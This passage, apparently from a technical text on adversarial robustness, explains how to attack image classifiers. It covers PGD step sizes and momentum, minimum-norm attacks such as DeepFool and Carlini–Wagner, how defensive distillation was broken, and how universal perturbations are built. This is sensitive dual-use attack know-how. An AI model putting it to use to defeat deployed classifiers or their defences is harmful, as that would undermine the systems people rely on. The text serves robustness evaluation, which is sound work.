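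The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because more steps do not make up for a bad step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at very small step sizes, which did not give better final results.

Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the budget and shortens them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the total number of steps. The first step size is 2ε, and the algorithm reviews its progress at checkpoints that become more frequent towards the end. In a 100-step run, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the algorithm halves the step size if either condition holds:

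1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the algorithm did not halve the step size there.

If a run jumps back and forth across a peak for its first 22 steps, about 11 of those steps raise the loss. The first condition requires 17, so the algorithm halves the step size. The second condition detects cycles that the first one misses, such as four small gains followed by a fall that cancels them. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and drops to 1/255 after four halvings.

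Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step attacks, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum. Every attack used 100 steps and five starts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The average gain over the best fixed setting was only one or two points. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that users don't have to guess the step size, since the best fixed one varied from model to model.

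Most of the exceptions were models on which 2ε was the best fixed step. Croce and Hein think these defences distort the loss so much that ordinary gradient steps fail, and that jumping between corners works better because it resembles a random search. An evaluator should therefore suspect gradient masking if 2ε beats smaller steps.

### Starting points and targeted runs

For an L∞ attack, the usual random start adds a number drawn uniformly from −ε to ε to each pixel, then clips the image to the valid range. This moves the starting point away from the original image, where the gradient may be misleading. With restarts, the attacker repeats the run from new random points and succeeds on an image if any run does. Extra restarts can never raise the measured robust accuracy, and each takes as much computation as the first run. If robust accuracy is still falling when the restarts end, the evaluator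 needs more restarts or a different attack.

Restarts can be wasteful because an untargeted loss tends to pull each run towards the same few classes. A targeted run pursues one wrong class even if another is closer at the start. For this purpose, Croce and Hein use a targeted form of DLR:

(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Here t is the target class. The denominator includes the fourth-highest logit because the original denominator could make the loss constant. On CIFAR-10, nine runs cover every wrong class. With more classes, the attacker can target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

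One experiment compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted runs from random starts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The difference was usually a few percentage points, but one CIFAR-10 model had 48.4% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. Part of the advantage may come from extra computation, since nine runs take 80% more gradient evaluations than five. On MNIST, however, the five untargeted runs usually did better despite using less computation. For instance, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 89.8% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 90.6% under the targeted one.

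### Momentum

Plain PGD forgets each gradient after using it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, instead add each new gradient to a running total and step along the sign of the total:

g_(t+1) = μ·g_t + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁

x_(t+1) = x_t + α·sign(g_(t+1))

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total remains. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives every step equal weight, even though gradient sizes vary a great deal during an attack. If the first two scaled gradients for a pair of pixels are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.2), plain PGD raises the second pixel at the first step and lowers it at the second. With μ = 1, the total after two steps is (1.5, 0.1), so both pixels keep rising.

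Dong and colleagues tested this method, called MI-FGSM, on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget ε of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, ten steps of ε/10 and μ = 1. They made the examples for Inception v3 and tried them on other networks. The last network in the table was trained on adversarial examples made for several models.

| Network | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
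| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum improved only transfer, as the white-box attack already succeeded every time. Transfer was best with μ near 1. As the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, transfer gradually fell for the plain method but stayed high with momentum. Dong and colleagues suggest that plain steps get stuck in small regions that only one network misclassifies, and that steadier directions move the image past them. They measured steadier directions with momentum, but note that steadier steps also produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm, which may itself help transfer.

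For white-box attacks, the evidence for momentum comes from the 43-model comparison, where PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 gave the lowest robust accuracy more often than any other fixed setting. Auto-PGD also uses mild momentum, with each move combining 75% of the new step and 25% of the previous move.

Later variants of MI-FGSM change where the attacker computes the gradient or how gradients accumulate across steps. NI-FGSM computes the gradient at a point further along the current direction, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) proposes EMI-FGSM. In tests by Tao and colleagues with a budget of 8/255, examples made for ResNet-34 fooled Inception v3 in 36.8% of cases with MI-FGSM, 38.1% with NI-FGSM and 47.4% with EMI-FGSM.

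### Step sizes that adapt to each pixel

Each sign step moves every pixel by α, so the attack may never settle at a maximum of the loss. Tao and colleagues object that the effective step size, α/|gᵢ|, depends only on the current gradient.

Dividing by a number that also reflects past gradients fixes this. AdaGrad, an established training method, divides by the root mean square of all the gradients so far for that pixel and reduces the overall step size in proportion to 1/√t. In the one-pixel example, where the loss peaks at 0.3, sign steps of 0.2 alternate between 0.2 and 0.4. If the loss is −(a − 0.3)², where a is the change to the pixel, AdaGrad with α = 0.2 goes to 0.2, 0.263, 0.286 and 0.295.

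Tao and colleagues' own method, AdaMI, applies the same idea to momentum. It divides the running total for each pixel by the square root of a moving average of that total's past squared values. These divisors form the diagonal of what they call an adaptive matrix. They prove that the average of the points AdaMI visits approaches the maximum when the loss is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points.

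They argue that the loss is roughly concave within a small budget, but Mądry and colleagues found dips between maxima, which is evidence against this. The proof therefore shows that AdaMI avoids one fault of sign steps, but it doesn't guarantee that AdaMI finds the worst perturbation for a deep network.

AdaMI's measured gains over MI-FGSM are small. On 1,000 ImageNet images, examples made for ResNet-34 transferred to seven other networks 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points more often with AdaMI. Both methods had a 100% success rate on ResNet-34 itself, so the test does not show whether AdaMI is better for white-box evaluation. Tao and colleagues describe the two methods' perturbations as about equally hard to see, but AdaMI's images were further from the originals by their own measure, FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images (34.6 against 30.3 for MI-FGSM). Momentum had a much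 larger effect on FID, since plain PGD scored 13.0. AdaMI took about 14% longer than MI-FGSM for the same ten steps.

### Spending a shared budget unevenly

Unlike an L∞ budget, an L1 budget limits the total change across all pixels, so the attacker must also decide how to divide that total among them. Two papers from 2026 study this choice when the change to each pixel is also capped.

*Don't Waste the Noise* allows an average change of 4/255 per value and caps most pixels at around 12/255, so an attacker can change only about a third of the image by the maximum amount. Before the attack starts, the method computes one extra gradient of the true class's logit to map how strongly each location affects the model. It scales this map, M, to an average of 1 and adds a term proportional to Σ(Mᵢ − 1)|δᵢ| to the loss, where δᵢ is the change at location i. This term rewards changes at locations of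 above-average importance and penalizes changes elsewhere, without altering the budget.

On ten robust models, the method's success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of three PGD-type attacks under the same limits. It put 19% to 30% of the total change into the most important tenth of the image, compared with about 11% for the other attacks. The importance map explains only part of the gain. On a CIFAR-10 model, the attack succeeded on 10.2% of images without a map, 14.2% with a randomly shuffled map, 14.5% with a map that reversed the order of importance, and 19.6% with the true map. Distributing the change unevenly therefore helps somewhat, whichever parts of the image change most.

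A version of PGD designed for L1 budgets, adapted to the same caps, is a stronger attack in this setting than the importance map. It succeeded on 32.6% of images for one CIFAR-10 model, against 18.0% for the map, and on 69.0% against 36.0% for an ImageNet model. The map improves attacks that spread the budget too evenly, but a method built for L1 is a better starting point for an attacker with an L1 budget.

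In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) examine how far L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They tested three L1 attacks on six standard models, lowering the cap on the change to any one value in stages. In all 18 combinations of attack and model, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the original success rate, and the median was 97%. The largest change to any value typically fell by 80%. Adversarially trained models varied more, so no single cap suits every model.

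The attack must apply the cap at every step. This kept success rates up to 88 points higher than clipping the finished perturbation, because clipping at the end leaves the freed budget unused. On one ImageNet model, a cap of 4/255 raised an attack's success rate from 63.5% to 67.3%. A tighter limit cannot create new adversarial examples, so the uncapped attack must have missed some that its limits allowed. Shirian and colleagues attribute such rises to the limited number of steps.

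### First settings for an L∞ attack

The settings below suit a white-box test of an image classifier with at least four classes. With fewer classes, the margin loss can replace the DLR loss. An image on which every run fails requires up to 1,000 gradient evaluations, compared with one for FGSM, but an evaluator can drop each image as soon as one run succeeds.

| Setting | First choice | Reason | Gradient evaluations per image |
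|---|---|---|---|
| Main loss | Targeted DLR | Unaffected by the scale of the logits | No extra |
| Targets | Every wrong class, or the nine with the highest logits | Makes the runs search in different directions | Up to 900 (nine runs) |
| Second loss | One untargeted run with cross-entropy | Can succeed where DLR fails, especially on randomised models | 100 |
| Steps per run | 100, or more if the loss is still rising | Leaves time for both large and small steps | 100 per run, included above |
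| Step size | Auto-PGD, starting at 2ε; otherwise a fixed ε/4 | The best fixed step varies between models | No extra |
| Starting point | Random point within the budget | Avoids relying on the gradient at the original image | No extra; each restart repeats the cost of a run |
| Momentum | 25% of the previous move | Reduces back-and-forth movement | No extra |
| Point to keep | Any mislabelled point, otherwise the one with the highest loss | The last step may be worse than an earlier one | No extra; stopping early saves some |

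## Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the answer

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD tests whether a perturbation of size at most ε can change each image's label, so measuring robust accuracy at a different ε requires another run. A minimum-norm attack estimates r(x, F), the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so one run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε.

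Suppose an attack finds the distances 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for five images on model A, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 for the same images on model B. Counting the distances above ε gives robust accuracy at each budget:

| Budget ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 40% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 40% |

Which model looks more robust depends on the budget, and this is true of real defences too. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed.

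A fixed budget is better when the threat model sets a limit or the evaluator wants confident errors. Searching for the smallest perturbation is more useful for comparing models without choosing an ε, or for an attacker who wants the least visible change. The search can miss smaller perturbations, so the distances it finds may overstate robustness.

### L-BFGS and the weight c

The condition "the label must change" has no useful gradient, because the label stays constant up to the boundary and then jumps. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, replaced it with the loss for a target label t. In the form that Xu and colleagues give, the problem is

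minimise c·‖δ‖₂² + L(θ, x + δ, t), with all pixels between 0 and 1

The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second moves the image towards the target. L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates curvature from successive gradients, solves the problem for one value of c. An outer search then adjusts c, and L-BFGS solves the problem again.

For example, if a single pixel changes by δ and the original class leads the target by 2 − 4δ, the label changes at δ = 0.5. With c = 4, the best δ is 0.33, which is too small to change the label. With c = 1, it is 0.67, which changes the label but is larger than necessary. Only c = 2 gives 0.5. The search should therefore find the largest c that still changes the label. The original paper specifies the smallest c, which would make sense only if c multiplied the loss. The method finds the exact minimum when the loss is convex, but only an approximation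 for a neural network.

Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small MNIST network with two hidden layers to 0% accuracy on its training images. The average change was 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two grey levels out of 255.

### DeepFool: calculating the distance to the boundary

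For a linear classifier with two classes, nobody needs to search. If the label is the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest route to the boundary runs straight along w, and the smallest L2 perturbation is

δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

In the earlier example with 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and a start at (1, 1), the score is 5 and ‖w‖₂² is 25. The formula gives δ = (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1 and moves the point to (0.4, 0.2), on the boundary.

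*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended this to deep networks. The method replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the approximation were exact, and repeats until the label changes. It then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often end on the boundary rather than beyond it. In the example, this changes the score from 0 to −0.1.

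With more classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing the gap between that class's score and the current class's score by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest class, which is not always the one with the second-highest score. A class that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 4 is 0.5 away, whereas one that trails by 1 with a gradient difference of length 1 is 1 away. For L∞, the step has the same sign pattern as in FGSM, but DeepFool calculates the step's length.

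The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbation relative to the size of the image, with the time per image.

| Network and data | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | not run | 0.047 (80 ms) |

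DeepFool matched or beat L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time, usually in fewer than three steps. The comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM is an L∞ method and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool 90% of the images. The gap on LeNet is smaller when measured in L∞, with an average relative perturbation of 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGSM. Xu and colleagues write that changes below 0.1 fool this network on over 90% of test digits, but the 0.10 in the DeepFool paper is the average relative size.

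DeepFool is greedy. It makes each step as short as possible from the current point without minimizing the overall distance from the original image, so the total perturbation can be larger than necessary.

### The saliency map attack: few pixels, large changes

Papernot and colleagues designed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) for the L0 norm in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The attack computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class's output with respect to every input value. For each pixel, let a be the effect of raising its value on the target class and b the summed effect on all the other classes. Among pixels with a above zero and b below zero, the attack changes the one with the largest −ab, then recomputes the Jacobian. It stops when the network outputs the target class or when too many pixels have changed.

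A pixel with a = 3 and b = −1 scores 3, and one with a = 2 and b = −2 scores 4, so the attack changes the second. A pixel with a = 5 and b = 1 is ineligible, although changing it would raise the target class's output the most.

The usual version of the attack scores pairs of pixels, and Carlini and Wagner found that it succeeds far less often without pairwise scoring. Scoring every pair in a 299 by 299 colour image takes about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations per step, so they recorded the attack as failing on ImageNet.

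### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum of L-BFGS but changed the second term:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·max(highest logit among the other classes − z_t, −κ)

Here c multiplies the loss term, so the search is for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. The term is the margin loss for target t, which stops decreasing once the target's score exceeds the highest other score by κ. With κ = 0, the term reaches zero when the two scores are equal, and while it is zero the attack only shrinks δ. A larger κ gives a more confident error and a larger perturbation.

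The cut-off makes c much easier to choose. In the one-pixel example, the term is max(2 − 4δ, 0), and every c of 0.25 or more gives exactly δ = 0.5, whereas cross-entropy gave that result for only one value of c. In a real network, a very large c still causes problems, because the first steps then move toward the target without keeping the perturbation small.

Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of the loss term on MNIST. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations were about 25% larger than those of the margin term for random targets. Its gradient grew from about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so a weight c on the loss term that was large enough to start the search was far too large by the end. A margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time.

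The attack keeps pixels valid by expressing each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimising w, which can take any value. Standard optimisers such as Adam can then run without clipping. Clipping after every step instead changed the perturbation size by at most 2%, so the loss term matters much more than this change of variables.

The other two norms need workarounds. The L0 version runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until the attack fails. For L∞, penalising the norm itself affects only the largest change, so the search swings back and forth between pixels. The attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by 10% after each success.

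The table compares average perturbation sizes on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3. It lists success rates only where they are below 99%.

| Norm and target | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, random | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0, random | JSMA on logits | 56 | 58 | 0% success |
| L2, easiest | Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
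| L2, easiest | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L∞, random | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞, random | Repeated FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| L∞, random | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The gains are large for L0 and L2 and small for L∞. Carlini and Wagner say their attacks found closer examples on every dataset and norm, but repeated FGSM did slightly better with the easiest target on CIFAR-10 (an L∞ distance of 0.0078 against 0.0092). Their L2 attack was 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

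### The case of defensive distillation

The attack became well known for breaking defensive distillation. This defence trains a first network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities, also at temperature T. In use, the second network runs without the division. Its designers had reported that the defence cut an earlier attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%, and *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also withstood FGSM.

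Removing the division by T after training makes the logits about T times larger. With T = 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Logits this large make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, as it did for the ballot classifiers, so L-BFGS and DeepFool failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Carlini and Wagner first showed this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They scaled the logits back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the network to output the chosen target class for 96.4% of images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

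Their full attack uses logits directly and succeeded on every image in all three norms. These are the average sizes for random targets:

| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. On CIFAR-10 it raised the L2 and L∞ distances to the adversarial examples by about 80%, but the resulting L∞ distance of 0.023 is still only 6 grey levels. They did not explain why FGSM kept failing on distilled networks even after they rescaled the logits.

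### Elastic-net, one-pixel and exact attacks

The elastic-net attack (EAD) penalises the L1 and L2 norms together, which favours perturbations that leave many pixels unchanged. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that it succeeds against some models that withstand L2 and L∞ attacks. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel, the smallest nonzero perturbation under L0. On a CIFAR-10 network with 85.5% accuracy, it changed the predicted label of 63.5% of test images.

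All these attacks give upper bounds on the true distance, but a verifier can find the distance itself. Xu and colleagues' "ground truth attack" uses a verifier named Reluplex, which turns the network and the image into a system of constraints and determines whether any point within radius ε gets a wrong label. If one does, the attacker reduces ε and runs Reluplex again. When Reluplex proves that none does, the last example found is the closest, to within the final reduction in ε.

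The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Each is either on or off, and the network is linear only while the pattern of on and off units stays fixed. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can rule out many patterns at once, and later programs are faster than Reluplex, but the worst-case running time still doubles with every unit. Exact distances are therefore practical mainly for small networks, where they can be used to measure how much larger an ordinary attack's perturbation is than the smallest one that works.

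### Adjusting the budget during the attack

Carlini and Wagner's search over c repeats the optimisation for each value. When testing loss terms, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each. Newer minimum-norm attacks combine the search and the optimisation in one run of around 1,000 steps.

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) and the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) resemble PGD with a moving budget. After each step, the attack shrinks the budget if the current point is misclassified and expands it otherwise. In the linear example, where the boundary is at distance 1, the budget would settle around 1. Other methods, such as ALMA and PDPGD, keep a weighted sum but update the weight as they go. For L0, σ-zero replaces the count of changed features with a smooth approximation that has a gradient.

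An evaluator can also turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by running it repeatedly, halving ε after a success and doubling it after a failure, then narrowing the interval between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded. Scionis and colleagues avoid these repeated runs with APGD_min, a version of Auto-PGD that estimates the distance to the boundary from the first gradient, much as DeepFool does, and then adjusts ε at every step.

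### Ranking the attacks

Papers that introduce a new attack usually compare it with others in a way that favours it, and the models, budgets and amounts of computation differ from paper to paper. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, using each implementation's default settings and at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

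For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found. These distances form the best available curve of robust accuracy against ε. An attack's score, called optimality, is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best curve up to ε₀. If ρ is 100%, the area is just the average distance, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀. For model A in the first table, suppose the listed distances are the best known. Then A* is 0.6 and ε₀ is 0.8. An attack that finds 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 has an area of 0.64 and an optimality of 0.16/0.20, or 80%.

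| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Optimality | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD for L1 |
| L2 | DDN, level with Auto-PGD | 92.9% | DDN |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD |

Auto-PGD did well even though it is designed for fixed perturbation budgets. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. An implementation of DeepFool scored only 46.8% for L∞ on CIFAR-10, partly because it stops at the first wrong label and leaves most of its allowance unused.

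The same attack could score very differently in different software. Auto-PGD for L1 on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% in the original code to about 26% in another library, whose default of five random starts used up the allowance before the search reached small perturbation budgets. On ImageNet with L∞, one library's version scored 97% and the original 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that the library's version used the DLR loss and the original used cross-entropy. The ranking therefore measures default settings as well as algorithms. They also found coding errors that made some attacks crash.

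### Combining attacks to estimate the whole curve

No attack in the benchmark reached 100% optimality, so a combination should do better than any single one. Scionis and colleagues built combinations from seven minimum-norm methods by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack raised average optimality most per pass. They chose the combinations on 17 defended models and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model.

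With 12,000 passes per image, the combination's optimality matched or exceeded AutoAttack's on all 13 models for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞. AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at only one ε per run, so they drew its curve by joining ten points with straight lines, which may have cost it a little. At the standard budgets, the results depended more on the norm:

| Norm | Models on which the combination matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in robust accuracy |
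|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower with the combination |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower with the combination |
| L∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points lower with AutoAttack |

For a single L∞ budget, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger, and it needed at most about 6,700 passes per image on these models. The combination works better for L2 or for a whole curve. Testing several norms also reveals weaknesses that testing only one would miss. A CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ attacks kept 66.7% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 but only 7.8% at an L1 budget of 12.

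More computation can only lower a model's curve, so an evaluator can reject a weak model early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, attacking the new model further cannot reverse their order, though a stronger attack on the established model still could.

The score compares an attack only with the others in the pool, so even an attack that scores near 100% may miss smaller perturbations that the others also miss. Every attack in this pool relies on the model's gradients, so a defence that masks the gradients can end up with a curve that is much too high.

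## One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes a model's answer on most images it is added to. The attacker computes δ once, in advance, and then only has to add it to each image. This suits an attacker who cannot run PGD on every new input or does not know beforehand what the input will be.

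Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions for a classifier F:

‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

share of images x with F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) ≥ a chosen target

The share in the second condition is the fooling rate. It compares the model's label before and after the perturbation, so computing it doesn't require the correct label.

Accuracy, unlike the fooling rate, depends on the correct label, and the two measures can differ considerably. Suppose a model labels 7 of 10 images correctly and a perturbation changes 6 of the model's labels. Four go from right to wrong, one goes from wrong to right, and one goes from one wrong label to another. The fooling rate is 60%, but accuracy falls by only 30 percentage points, from 70% to 40%. The drop in accuracy cannot exceed the fooling rate. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*,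 prefer to report accuracy because a perturbation that corrects a mistake raises the fooling rate.

### The DeepFool loop

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the perturbation up image by image. The algorithm starts with δ = 0 and a set of training images, then repeats these operations:

1. Take the next image x. If x + δ already gets a different label from x, skip it.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find a small extra change r that takes x + δ across the decision boundary.
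3. Add r to δ and project the result onto the budget.
4. After each full pass through the images, stop if the fooling rate has reached the target.

A step that helps change the label of one image can undo the effect on another. Suppose δ = (δ₁, δ₂) changes two pixels within an L∞ budget of 0.5. Image A changes label when δ₁ is at least 0.3, image B when δ₂ is at least 0.4, and image C when δ₁ − δ₂ is at least 0.3.

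| Pass and image | Extra change | δ after projection | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, A | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, 0) | A, C |
| 1, B | (0, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | A, B |
| 1, C | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.5, 0.2) | A, C |
| 2, A | none | (0.5, 0.2) | A, C |
| 2, B | (0, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.4) | A, B |
| 2, C | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.5, 0.3) | A |

Fooling all three images would require δ₁ to be at least 0.7, which is outside the budget. The best possible fooling rate is therefore two in three, and the first pass achieves it. The second pass and every later one end with only one image fooled. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the loop is not guaranteed to converge, so an attacker should keep the best δ found so far.

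In the ImageNet experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images, ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. The budgets were 10 for L∞ and 2,000 for L2, on the 0 to 255 scale. For comparison, an average image has an L2 length of about 50,000. These are the fooling rates:

| Network | L∞, training images | L∞, validation images | L2, training images | L2, validation images |
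|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The fooling rates on new images are almost the same as on the images used to compute the perturbation. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

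The perturbations also transfer between networks, to varying degrees. With the L∞ budget, the one made for VGG-19 fooled the other five networks on 54% to 74% of images, while the one made for GoogLeNet did so on 39% to 46%. Processing the training images in a different order produces a different perturbation. Five perturbations made for GoogLeNet this way were nearly perpendicular to one another, so a network has many universal perturbations.

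### Raising the average loss with mini-batches

Shafahi and colleagues drop the image-by-image loop and apply PGD to the average loss over N training images:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

At each step, the attacker draws a small batch of images, averages their gradients, moves δ in the direction that raises the average loss, and projects δ back onto the allowed set. This is called stochastic PGD because each step uses a random sample of the images. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) also uses PGD on a loss averaged over many images.

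Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a single image can dominate the average. With ten classes, suppose one perturbation gives four images losses of 40, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives each of them a loss of 3. The first has the higher average, 10.1 against 3, but fools only one image, while the second fools all four. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at a value β. With β = 9, the averages become 2.3 and 3, so the second perturbation now has the higher average. An image whose loss is above the cap contributes no gradient, so only the other images determine the next update. Against Inception v3, a cap of 9 produced a stronger attack than no cap.

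They compared stochastic PGD with the DeepFool loop on two ImageNet networks, giving both methods the same 5,000 images and ten passes. The figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared with the fooling rates above.

| | Inception v1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered validation images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the DeepFool loop | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under stochastic PGD | 19.8% | 22.5% |
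| Time for the DeepFool loop | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time for stochastic PGD | 482 s | 953 s |

Stochastic PGD is faster because it processes a whole batch at once and needs only one gradient per image at each step, whereas DeepFool runs a separate search for each image. The type of step also affects how much the perturbation lowers accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 network, steps proportional to the raw gradient reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 42.6%, while sign steps reduced it to 13.8%. Raw gradient steps with momentum worked just as well as sign steps, reducing accuracy to 13.1%.

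### Deng and Karam's enhanced PGD

Deng and Karam (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack via Enhanced Projected Gradient Descent*, kept the image-by-image loop but changed how it computes each update. According to the abstract, the method raises the target model's loss by backpropagation and accumulates small updates on one perturbed image after another. Their later paper, *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020), describes the method, UPGD, as the DeepFool loop with PGD in place of DeepFool and momentum added.

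The attacker thus adds the current δ to an image, uses PGD to raise the loss on the result, adds the change to δ, and moves on to the next image. The abstract and the later summaries give no update formula and don't specify how many steps each image receives or whether the momentum total carries over from one image to the next.

Switching the inner attack from DeepFool to PGD probably helps in two ways. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so a small change made for the next image can restore the original label, as happens with B and C in the example. PGD can push an image further into the wrong class because the loss keeps rising beyond the boundary. Small updates also limit how far any one image can move δ. Deng and Karam's texture experiments don't test PGD and momentum separately, so they don't show how much each contributes.

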